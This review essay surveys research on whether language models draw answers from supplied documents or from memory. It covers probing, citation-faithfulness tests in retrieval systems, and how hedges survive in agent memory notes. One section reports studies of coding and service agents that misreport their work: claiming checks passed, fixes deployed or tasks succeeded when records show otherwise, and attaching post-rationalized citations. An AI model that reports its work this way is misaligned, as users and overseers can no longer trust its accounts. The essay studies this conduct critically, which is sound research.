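In ordinary use, a document often contains facts the model learned in training. If a user supplies an encyclopedia article on Norway and asks for the capital, the model will write "Oslo" whether or not it uses the article, so researchers can't use the answer to label the example as reading or recall. Removing the article doesn't help, because the answer stays the same and only the phrase "according to the article" should change. Tests of whether a citation is genuine face the same problem.

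Tighidet and colleagues left to future work the case where a text repeats information the model had already learned. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. They found that models behaved consistently with or without such a text, so they left the case out of their main results.

In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) tried to measure directly how much of a model's answer comes from the prompt and how much from memory. They gave nine models up to 50 short facts from a Wikipedia article and asked for a description of its topic. With longer inputs, about 70% of the sentences in the answers followed from the supplied facts, and the researchers counted the rest as recalled. For example, when GPT-4o received four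 facts about the Boeing 717, it added that the aircraft seats up to 117 passengers.

The 30% is a reasonable estimate of what the models added, though they may have invented some of it instead of remembering it. The 70% is harder to interpret because a sentence that matches the input could still come from memory. The researchers chose Wikipedia because the models had probably learned from it, and found that the models wrote similar descriptions when given no facts.

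In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) avoid the labelling problem by making only one source available. They take a passage from Wikipedia and test whether the model can name a person, place or organisation in it without being given the passage. If it can, they remove every mention of the name and prompt the model to supply it, so the answer has to come from memory. If it can't, they leave the name in, so the answer has to come from the passage. Nothing in the passage contradicts what the model learned in training.

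Their main probe is a linear classifier applied to a weighted average of the activations across layers, with the weights learned in training. They report macro-F1, the average over the two classes of a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. At the first token of the answer, the probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the end of the name, a slightly more complex version reached 0.96. Classifiers given only the text of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording account for some of the result but not most of it.

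The probe also did better than that of Tighidet and colleagues on contradictions, which it had never seen in training:

| Model | Probe trained on contradictions | Probe trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Brink and colleagues take this as a reason to train without contradictions, which they say mix up the source of an answer with the way the model resolves a conflict. The argument is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contradictions, because their probe also reads a later token and combines all the layers, while the older one reads a single layer.

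In their training data, the prompt contains the answer when the model had to read it there and not otherwise, so a probe could succeed by detecting repeated words. To test this, they took questions the model could answer from memory and put the right answer into an unrelated passage in the prompt. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a small neural network's fell to 0.54, close to guessing. The linear probe therefore detects more than repetition, but repetition still causes errors fairly often. An irrelevant passage alone caused far fewer errors, and the linear probe still classed 92% of answers to known questions as recalled.

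When both the passage and the model's memory contained the answer, the probe classed 87.1% of cases as reading, so it isn't only detecting whether a fact is in memory. Brink and colleagues also conclude that models rely mainly on the text when both sources are available. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that relevant text can stop a model from using knowledge it needs. On one set of biology questions, Llama 3.1 70B answered "unknown" 24% of the time with no text, and 63% of the time with a text that supplied only part of what it needed, although it knew the rest. But nobody knows which source the model actually used in the 87.1% of cases, and the probe's sensitivity to repeated words would also raise that figure.

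### Comparing activations with and without a document

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, start from the same difficulty and compare two runs of the same model. One run has a document in the prompt, and the other has only the request. At each chosen layer $\ell$, they subtract the activations at the last token without the document, $h^0_\ell$, from those with it, $h^c_\ell$, and measure the difference along one direction $v_\ell$:

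$$s_\ell = (h^c_\ell - h^0_\ell) \cdot v_\ell$$

By default, $v_\ell$ is the direction in which these differences vary most across a set of documents. Each document yields one number per layer, for a total of 10 to 23. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data. The reasoning is that a document the model has seen before should change the model's computation differently from a new one.

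The main test used 250 Wikipedia passages for each of nine models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The method's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for standard scores based on the probability the model assigns to the text.

Even a perfect score on this test would not identify the source of a sentence. A model can read a document that it also saw in training, or answer from memory when the document in its context is new. Yu and colleagues say explicitly that the method does not certify which source any individual output used. The test would not help with the agent investigating the failed job, because last night's log is certainly not in the training data and the engineer wants to know whether the agent read it.

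There is also reason to doubt that the method detects training data. The passages come from WikiMIA, a benchmark that separates "seen" from "unseen" text by date. According to the paper, the seen passages are from before March 2017 and the unseen ones from after February 2018. But all nine models came out in 2024, so their training data very probably included Wikipedia text from after 2018. The classifier may instead have learned to tell older passages from newer ones.

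Seen and unseen text in several benchmarks can easily be told apart without a language model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a classifier on only the words in six datasets of seen and unseen text, including WikiMIA. It often separated the two groups better than detectors that had access to a language model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that text-only classifiers beat the best published detectors on both WikiMIA and BookMIA, a set of book extracts that Yu and colleagues use as a second test. *FiMMIA* (2025) examined several more recent benchmarks for text and images and found that most also had severe differences between their seen and unseen examples.

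Yu and colleagues ran controls, but none matched the passages by date. When they paired seen and unseen passages on similar topics, AUROC changed by less than 0.06. This makes topic an unlikely explanation, but two passages about the same football club can still mention different seasons. Shuffling the labels reduced the score to chance, which shows only that the classifier had not simply fitted noise. Adding noise to blocks of layers also lowered the score in some cases, which shows where the classifier's information was but not whether the model uses it to produce its answer.

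On a stricter benchmark, the result disappeared:

| Benchmark | What separates "seen" from "unseen" text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Date of the Wikipedia text | 0.71–0.95 |
| BookMIA | Whether the book is in a known training collection | 0.84–0.97 |
| MIMIR | Random split of the Pile, with later filtering | 0.49–0.55 |

Meeus and colleagues describe MIMIR as the product of a random split between seen and unseen texts. If so, a simple explanation for the collapse is that the method could no longer use the date to tell the two groups apart. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to the seen and unseen texts coming from different collections. That is hard to accept, because it conflicts with a random split and because such a difference should make the groups easier to separate.

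The MIMIR result doesn't prove that the method fails, though. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) introduced the benchmark and used it to test detection methods on Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. Even there, most methods did little better than chance, partly because seen and unseen texts often overlap. Yu and colleagues tested other models, which may have seen many of the "unseen" Wikipedia articles elsewhere. If so, many of the labels would be wrong for those models, and no method could predict them.

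### Asking models which words were their own

Yu and colleagues take the idea of comparing two kinds of processing from Marcia Johnson and colleagues' research on human memory. According to Johnson, people judge where a memory came from by its qualities. Memories of things they perceived tend to have more sensory detail and context, and memories of things they imagined have more traces of the thinking that produced them. Telling the two apart is called reality monitoring.

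*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a word-pair task from this research for six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In half the trials, the prompt contains two words and the model copies the second. In the other half, the prompt contains one word and the model generates a second to go with it. The model then labels the second word as external or self-generated and rates its confidence.

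In the first experiment, Ranjan and colleagues asked the question straight away. All six models identified all their own words, but their accuracy on supplied words ranged from below 50% to 100%. The strongest predictor of an error was an earlier failure to copy the supplied word, which Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination. If the prompt gives "pillow" and the model writes "blanket", its later claim that it produced the word is arguably true, although it is scored as wrong.

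Gemma 3 12B's results show why copying errors and source errors need separate counts. When the model did the whole task in a single reply, it miscopied 63% of the supplied words but gave the right source for all 53 that it copied correctly. When the task was split into four turns, it miscopied only 10%, but it gave the right source for just 54% of the words it copied correctly, which is little better than guessing.

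In the second experiment, the models worked through a block of word pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of the words they had produced themselves. Ranjan and colleagues interpret this reversal as consistent with Johnson's framework, in which perceptual detail helps people recognise what came from outside. But a model that usually answers "outside" would produce the same pattern, and the average of the two figures is only 57%.

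The researchers' analysis supports the second reading. They calculated $d'$, which measures how differently a model responds to the two kinds of word and is 0 if it can't tell them apart. Without feedback, most models scored close to 0. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring 2.0 in the shorter conversations and 1.6 in the longer ones. Miscopied words don't explain the failures this time, because accuracy was still far from perfect on words the models had copied correctly.

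Telling the models after each answer whether they were right barely changed their average accuracy, which became 57% for both kinds of word. Llama 3.3 70B improved slightly in the shorter conversations, but more often than not it now gave wrong answers higher confidence ratings than right ones. Gemma 3 12B began to give systematically reversed answers. Across all six models, confidence after the delay was almost unrelated to whether the source judgement was correct.

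The delayed test resembles an agent's work more closely than the immediate one, because an agent may write its report many steps after opening a file. In both tests, the conversation contained the information needed to answer, but the models failed to use it. The experiments examined only the models' answers, so the activations might still have distinguished supplied words from generated ones. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined activations directly and found that a model's internal representation of who wrote a passage depends more on the passage's style than on the label identifying its author.

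## Whether a cited source is the one the model used

Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents, put the passages they find into the prompt, and have the model add numbered citations to its answer. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A reader who follows a citation can check whether the passage supports the answer, but can't see whether the model got the answer from it.

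*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also retrieved and causally affected what the model wrote.

In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model receives two documents. One states that the capital is Berlin, and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. That citation is correct, but it is faithful if the model took the answer from the document and post-rationalized if the model knew the answer from training and then attached a document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases. A citation of the nightlife document would be easier to identify as wrong, because that document mentions Berlin without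 stating that it is the capital.

This definition is stricter than asking only where a claim came from, because the source must also support the claim. If a model misreads a date in a document and cites the document for the wrong date, the citation correctly identifies where the error came from, but it isn't faithful under this definition.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues reason that adding irrelevant text to the prompt should not change a faithful citation, provided the answer stays the same. To test a model's citations, they have it answer a question from retrieved documents. They then copy a few cited words from the answer into a different document, run the model again, and check whether it cites the altered document for the same statement. The copied fragments average two to four tokens, such as "Emperor penguin", and most contain no information that could support an answer.

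Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5 7B. One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger plays the Joker" and cited passage 1, from the article on Ledger, which says so. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

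The original test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. Wallat and colleagues ran a compressed 4-bit version on Natural Questions, with five documents per question. When they pasted the words into a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

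These percentages cover only the reruns in which the model repeated the original statement, 63% to 70% of the total. Cohere's prompt also has the model write a complete answer without citations before it writes the cited version. The model then has a finished answer to match against the documents, which may make post-rationalization more likely than in systems that cite as they write.

### A control without planting

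A raw rate can mislead, because the model might have cited the altered passage even without the pasted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate from a control run:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites} \mid \text{control})$$

In the main version of the experiment, the researchers paste the words into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. Removing the words restores the original prompt. Because the model always picks the most likely token, it then reproduces its original answer, which doesn't cite that passage, so the control rate is zero by construction.

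The control reversed the result when the researchers pasted the words into a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The new answer cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the pasted words, the model cited the passage every time, because the researchers had selected it for being cited. Pasting in the words therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. Without the control, the same rates would have looked like widespread post-rationalization.

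When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, planting did have an effect of 11 to 20 points, though only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. The 55% in the original study, by Wallat and colleagues, also comes from documents cited for something else. But they looked for a citation on the copied statement itself, so this objection doesn't explain their figure.

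For the main version, the table gives the attributable rate for Qwen2.5 7B and for three search agents trained from it:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (questions about Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text, longer answers) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

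Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as about one citation in seven, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. The rate on RAGTruth is low, so no single figure describes a model across datasets. On Natural Questions, all five passages came from the same document for 37% of the questions, so some of the moved citations may have pointed to another part of the right article.

The new rates are well below the original 57%, partly because Khan and Bhuyan count every rerun, while Wallat and colleagues left some out. If those omitted reruns counted as failures to cite, the 57% would fall to between 36% and 40%, and the 12% for random documents would fall to 9%. Khan and Bhuyan found a similar rate, 11%, on the same dataset after swapping in a passage from another question. Differences in the model, the prompt or the choice of words to paste could explain the remaining gap.

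### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

The three search agents were trained with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded final answers matching a reference. The reward did not depend on whether a citation named the passage the agent had used. Across the twelve comparisons with the base model, changes in the attributable rate ranged from −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant change was a 3.0-point increase for R-Search on RAGTruth.

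Khan and Bhuyan calculate that their samples would probably have revealed a change of about seven points in either direction. Their confidence intervals rule out any improvement larger than that. They don't rule out a larger harm, since the interval for Search-R1 on QAMPARI extends to an increase of 9.7 points.

The agents also worked under unfamiliar conditions, because Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and did not let the agents search. Training could still affect citations when an agent chooses its own sources. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the questions from Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. Khan and Bhuyan also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they didn't test a version trained on the same data by ordinary fine-tuning.

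### What a moved citation shows

In the Heath Ledger case, pasting in four words changed the citation, so the citation depends at least partly on surface wording. That is good evidence against treating it as a record of where the answer came from, but it doesn't show that the model answered from memory in the original run. The model may have taken the answer from passage 1 and cited it for that reason, then been misled by the pasted words in the rerun.

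Planting can also change how the model arrives at its answer. With the words added, passage 4 ended in "Heath Ledger plays the", and the new answer began with those words. The model may have copied them, in which case passage 4 did affect the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

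Khan and Bhuyan raise another possible reading, which is that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions. Their prompt told the model to use only the passages, and the altered passage did contain the claim's words. This reading is fairly plausible in the Ledger case, because a passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to supporting the answer. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked a sample of the moved citations by hand to see how often this reading applies.

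A citation that stays in place shows even less. A model could recall Ledger's name from training and cite the article about him because the names match. Four stray words elsewhere might not outweigh that match, so the post-rationalized citation would pass the test. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) makes this a realistic concern. In its patching experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the person or place in the question also appeared in the document, and the activations at the answer itself were not among the most decisive.

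The same weakness affects a proposal by Khan and Bhuyan to penalise models in training whenever a citation follows the planted words. They always plant the words at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore out-of-place words there, without becoming any more likely to cite what it used.

### Changing a fact in the passages

If a passage produced an answer, changing the relevant fact in it should change the answer or how the model reaches it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test this with numbers, mostly dates. They find a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. They conclude that the model used the passages if it reports the false value, and that it answered from memory if it repeats the original.

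When the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5 7B wrote 1967. When they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it wrote 1037 but still cited two of the passages. The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at 13.3%. The four largest models tested gave a citation for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

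The rate depends on how believable the false value is. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably behaving well, so the lower figure is the better guide. The original value also has to be removed from everything the model reads. An earlier version of the procedure left it in the passages' titles, which raised the measured rate for this model from 8.2% to 18.7%.

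Like the probes trained on contradictions, this test depends on the model's memory and the text disagreeing. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims. It followed the false value in 191 of those, but that doesn't show whether, before the edit, it used its memory or the text.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether automated support checks could find the claims that came from memory. The checks used models trained to judge whether one text implies another, and the main one had an average AUROC of 0.51, about chance. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check passes.

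That explanation fits ordinary use but not this experiment, where the edit had removed the original value from every passage. For Qwen2.5 7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. Checking whether the claimed value appeared in the cited passage would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checkers apparently failed to notice changed dates, which is a more ordinary weakness. With unedited passages, even a perfect support check would not detect when the model had added a correct citation afterwards.

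### Removing passages

Another approach measures how much each part of the prompt affects the answer, without relying on the model's citations. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this contributive attribution, as opposed to corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports the answer. If the model's answer comes from misreading a sentence, a contributive method should identify that sentence, whereas a corroborative method may find no supporting text.

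ContextCite splits the supplied text into parts, usually sentences, and removes a random selection of them. It calculates how probable the original answer is given what remains, and repeats this with other random selections. In one example, 32 repetitions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. It then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was kept and 0 if it was removed, and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer. The weight $w_i$ is sentence $i$'s attribution score. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero because a few sentences usually account for most of an answer.

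The method has trouble when the same information is available twice. Suppose that, in invented figures, the original answer has a probability of 0.95 when the model has a passage stating the fact and 0.10 when it has none. If two passages state the fact, removing either one changes nothing, because the other is still there. Random removal does a little better, since it sometimes removes both:

| Situation | Drop in probability when only passage 1 is removed | Linear weight of passage 1 |
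|---|---|---|
| Only passage 1 states the fact | 0.85 | 5.1 |
| Passages 1 and 2 both state it | 0 | 2.6 |
| Only passage 1 states it, but the model also knows it (0.90 with no passage) | 0.05 | 0.7 |

The weights don't include the push towards zero, which would lower them further. In the second row, both passages get the same weight even if the model took the answer entirely from one of them. In the third row, the model's memory acts as a second copy that nobody can remove. The low score could mean the model ignored the passage, or that it read the passage but would have given the same answer without it.

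Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measure this difference between a passage being sufficient for an answer and being necessary for it. With Qwen3 32B, the part of the text that ContextCite ranked highest recovered 57% of the accuracy that the full text added when used alone, but removing only that part lost just 7%. Sufficiency tests help when the text contains duplicate passages, but they show only that a passage could have produced the answer, not that it did.

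Later methods still remove text but measure the effect differently. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the linear model and compares the language model's next-token probabilities with and without each sentence. Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite and three other removal-based methods on models they had trained on some of the supplied text. The methods' scores could not distinguish the text used in training from the rest, with accuracy of at most 52% where guessing would give 50%. This is a severe test, because whether a text was in training doesn't show which source the model used.

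Abbas and colleagues' labels are closer to actual use. ContextCite did no better on them, with an AUROC of 0.51 for Qwen2.5 7B. The best signals compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, and their AUROC averaged 0.79 across six models. But these signals mainly detect whether the model already knew the value. Their AUROC fell to 0.65 among claims that Qwen2.5 7B already knew.

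### Agents' reports of checks

An agent's source phrases, such as "according to the logs" or "all tests pass", are in one respect easier to check than citations, because the record of its commands shows whether it opened the log or ran the tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, warn that such a record must distinguish the evidence that supports a conclusion from the steps that influenced it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action but isn't evidence for any conclusion. None of the benchmarks in their survey evaluates the whole chain from source to final claim.

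Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports, or 37%. That figure includes false or unsupported claims of any kind about the work, such as technical explanations and promises that a fix will hold, so the rate of misreported sources must be lower.

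A separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong gives some idea of how much lower. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, 6% misreported the result of a check, 4% misreported an action, and only three credited information to the wrong source. But users mostly challenge claims that turn out to be wrong. If an agent guessed the contents of a log correctly, the user would have had no reason to object, so this method would miss many unfaithful source phrases.

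In many of the cases, the agent had done a real check but reported more than the check established. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line, then reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that the summary line can appear even when there are errors. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for an older version.

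Other studies also suggest that inventing checks outright is less common than overstatement. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents. Recorded commands were readable for two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and showed that both ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. The study still confirmed 13 overstated claims across the four agents. In one, the agent reported that its single test passed, but the code failed every hidden test.

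A check can also become outdated before the agent reports it. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which AI agents build and modify other agents, found nine final reports that claimed completion but conflicted with the records. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion did. In four of the six conflicting reports on building a new agent, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

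One of the nine closely resembles a misquoted log. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The study also examined agents that had been modified and then put to work. In 13 of 33 cases, the agent's account of what it had done did not match the logs.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) shows that a report can accurately reflect a real check and still be false. Researchers asked an agent to repair a database while a hidden process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test write succeeded in the short gap before the fault returned. When nothing restored the fault, all 17 reports were correct.

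Most larger studies compare an agent's claim of success with the actual outcome, which tests whether the claim is true but not what it was based on. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that customer-service agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently. Such false claims made up about 6% of all 9,876 runs. In a separate set of app-based tasks with older models such as GPT-4o, agents claimed success in 76% of the failures where they stated an outcome.

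More recent models still make this error. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents control robots and report whether they had succeeded. Three set-ups based on recent models wrongly claimed success in 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts.

Agents may also leave out whether they checked anything. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a tool for requesting human help when something outside their control blocked the work. A judge model found that the requests nearly always named the obstacle, but 36% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified.

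Comparing reports with records works best when the judge is told what to look for. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full record and asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. With instructions based on their catalogue of common errors, it caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms. Advani's judges, which were older models, did much worse and tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success.

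When the agent reported a job failure at 02:14 "according to the logs", that phrase was unfaithful if the record shows that no command opened the log and no earlier output contained it. If the agent did open the log, and the log gives that time, the agent may still have taken it from another agent's summary that it had read earlier. Removing either the log or the summary would then leave the sentence unchanged, because the other still gives the time.

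## What models make of qualifiers they read

Much of what an agent reports comes from text that someone else wrote, often with hedges. If an agent reads in another agent's summary that the overnight job "apparently failed at 02:14", it can pass on the doubt only if it registers "apparently". A qualifier here means any hedge, source phrase or warning attached to a claim. It can get lost when a model reads it in a prompt, when software condenses a conversation into stored notes, or when developers train a model on the text.

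### In the prompt

Zhou and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding "I'm sure" or "I've heard it's" to a question changes how accurately a model answers. More recent work measures how much such phrases weaken a claim.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was to be true. In other runs, the prompt also contained a sentence that should raise or lower that probability. Wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, for example, but news of a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. The extra sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang measured how far the stated probability moved in the expected direction:

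$$s = d\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability without the extra sentence, $p_1$ is the probability with it, and $d$ is +1 if the sentence should raise the probability and −1 if it should lower it.

In 13 of the 15 configurations tested, "someone said" reduced the average movement, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. For GPT-6.1 Sol it fell from 25.3 to 19.9 points, so the report still had about four-fifths of the effect of the plain statement. The table shows the average change in probability for six of the models:

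| Model | Opposing sentence, stated | Opposing sentence, reported | Supporting sentence, stated | Supporting sentence, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +25.9 | +23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +25.4 | +24.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | −28.7 | −23.5 | +27.9 | +24.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | −21.3 | −18.3 | +15.9 | +15.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −25.6 | −25.7 | +14.4 | +4.7 |
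| gpt-oss-120b | −17.3 | −17.2 | +17.8 | +16.1 |

The first four models discounted hearsay mainly when it counted against the statement. OLMo 2 did the opposite, and gpt-oss-120b hardly discounted hearsay. Jhang noticed these differences only after seeing the results and did not test them separately.

Probabilities also moved in the wrong direction more often after a report than after a plain statement. For OLMo 2, this happened in 22.1% of cases after a report and 16.3% after a plain statement. Jhang concludes that reporting changes the direction of movement as well as its size. A simpler explanation may be that a model's answers vary from run to run, and this variation outweighs the real effect more often when the effect is smaller.

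It is also unclear how large the discount should be. The dataset records only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability, and Jhang makes no claim about the right amount. Most people would probably believe an anonymous remark about a water festival, so a small discount may be reasonable in that case.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, July 2026) compared 19 ways of telling a model something false, such as that London is the capital of France. It tested 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, only on facts that each model otherwise got right, and counted how often the model switched to the false answer.

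Averaged across models, "might be" and reports of someone's belief, such as "My brother believes", were significantly less persuasive than a random ranking of the 19 types would predict. Appeals to a named authority, such as the World Factbook, were significantly more persuasive. "I've heard that" was not significantly more or less persuasive, so there is no clear evidence that the models treated hearsay differently from the average wording.

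A model can accept a false answer in this test without misreading the qualifier. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more persuasive wordings, and a model may accept that claim because it was asked to suppose it. Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer of the false claims. In several model families, the differences between kinds of wording also grew with model size, which suggests that larger models are more sensitive to how a speaker presents a claim.

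Turkish has a direct past-tense suffix (as in *gördü*) and an indirect one, so it can be used to test whether a model adjusts its wording to a source it has just read about. Karakaş and Şimşek had 75 native speakers complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". Both sources are second-hand, so a suffix that marked only the type of source should be equally common after each. But among answers with one of the two suffixes, speakers used the direct form 68% of the time after trustworthy sources and 52% after untrustworthy ones.

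On a larger set of 200 sentences, ten language models did not reliably follow people in using the direct form more often after trustworthy sources than after untrustworthy ones. Gemma 3 27B came closest, using the direct form 97.9% of the time after trustworthy sources and 84.5% after untrustworthy ones when the prompt asked for a past-tense verb. With a more open prompt, Orbita shifted in the opposite direction, from 67.5% after trustworthy sources to 81.5% after untrustworthy ones. When the models had to choose between two given forms, eight of the ten shifted in the same direction as people, but none of these shifts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

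The experiment measures only which suffix a model chooses, so a model could detect that the neighbour is unreliable and still write the direct form by default. None of the models tested was a leading one, and several produced few usable answers.

### In stored notes

Agents that work across many sessions often rely on memory software, which condenses past conversations into short notes. The word-pair experiments showed that models can lose track of which words they were given even while the conversation is still in the prompt. An agent working from stored notes usually no longer has the original text, so it can't recover a qualifier that the software dropped.

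In *Manufactured Confidence* (June 2026), Kwon studied this using an agent that decides who may open which files. In most tests, a fictional employee called Alice has the lowest clearance, but the agent's notes describe her as an administrator. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to turn conversations into standalone facts.

Kwon reports that both products rewrote a casual, hedged remark about Alice's promotion as a confident fact in all five wordings tested. The five remarks are casual, but none contains a hedge such as "probably" or "reportedly". The products left out that a user had mentioned the promotion in passing, which matters, but these tests don't show them removing doubt.

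A smaller test with a third product, Zep, is better evidence because its remarks contained real qualifiers and concerned twelve different people. Zep recorded 11 of 12 "rumor has it" remarks as flat fact and dropped the attribution from all 12 attributed claims. It never recorded a "probably" remark as flat fact. Zep also kept the original remarks, so an agent that looked them up could still find the qualifiers.

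Notes can also become outdated. In one set of conversations, Alice really had been promoted, but she later lost the role in a session the software never processed. LangMem stored a note that she was promoted "last week", which becomes misleading when the agent reads it in a later month. With notes like these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the same conversation also mentioned that Alice had lost the role, both products updated their notes and the agent granted none of the requests.

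To find out which qualifiers would help if they survived, Kwon put the claim that Alice is an administrator directly into the prompt as a note, with different markers. The table shows the share of requests that each model wrongly granted, out of 20 decisions per cell:

| Marker in the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| "reportedly" | 85% | 85% | 60% |
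| "apparently" | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| "allegedly" | 35% | 35% | 75% |
| "someone said" | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "I heard" | 0% | 25% | 85% |
| "rumor has it" | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| "probably" | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| "unverified" | 0% | 0% | 15% |

"Apparently" made no difference to GPT-4o mini or Llama, but it sometimes stopped Claude from acting on the claim. All three models discounted "rumor has it" much more. The effect of "I heard" varied most, from Claude, which never acted on the claim, to Llama, which treated it as a plain statement. Keeping the source phrase in a note may therefore make one agent more cautious without affecting another that reads it.

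A model may notice the marker and still make the wrong decision. Kwon searched the models' explanations for signs that they had noticed the doubt in "reportedly". GPT-4o mini and Llama mentioned it in none of the 19 cases where they granted access. Claude mentioned a concern about the evidence in 18 of 19 and granted access anyway. The search looked only for keywords, and a written explanation may not describe what produced the decision, but Claude's error seems to come from requiring too little evidence, not from missing the word.

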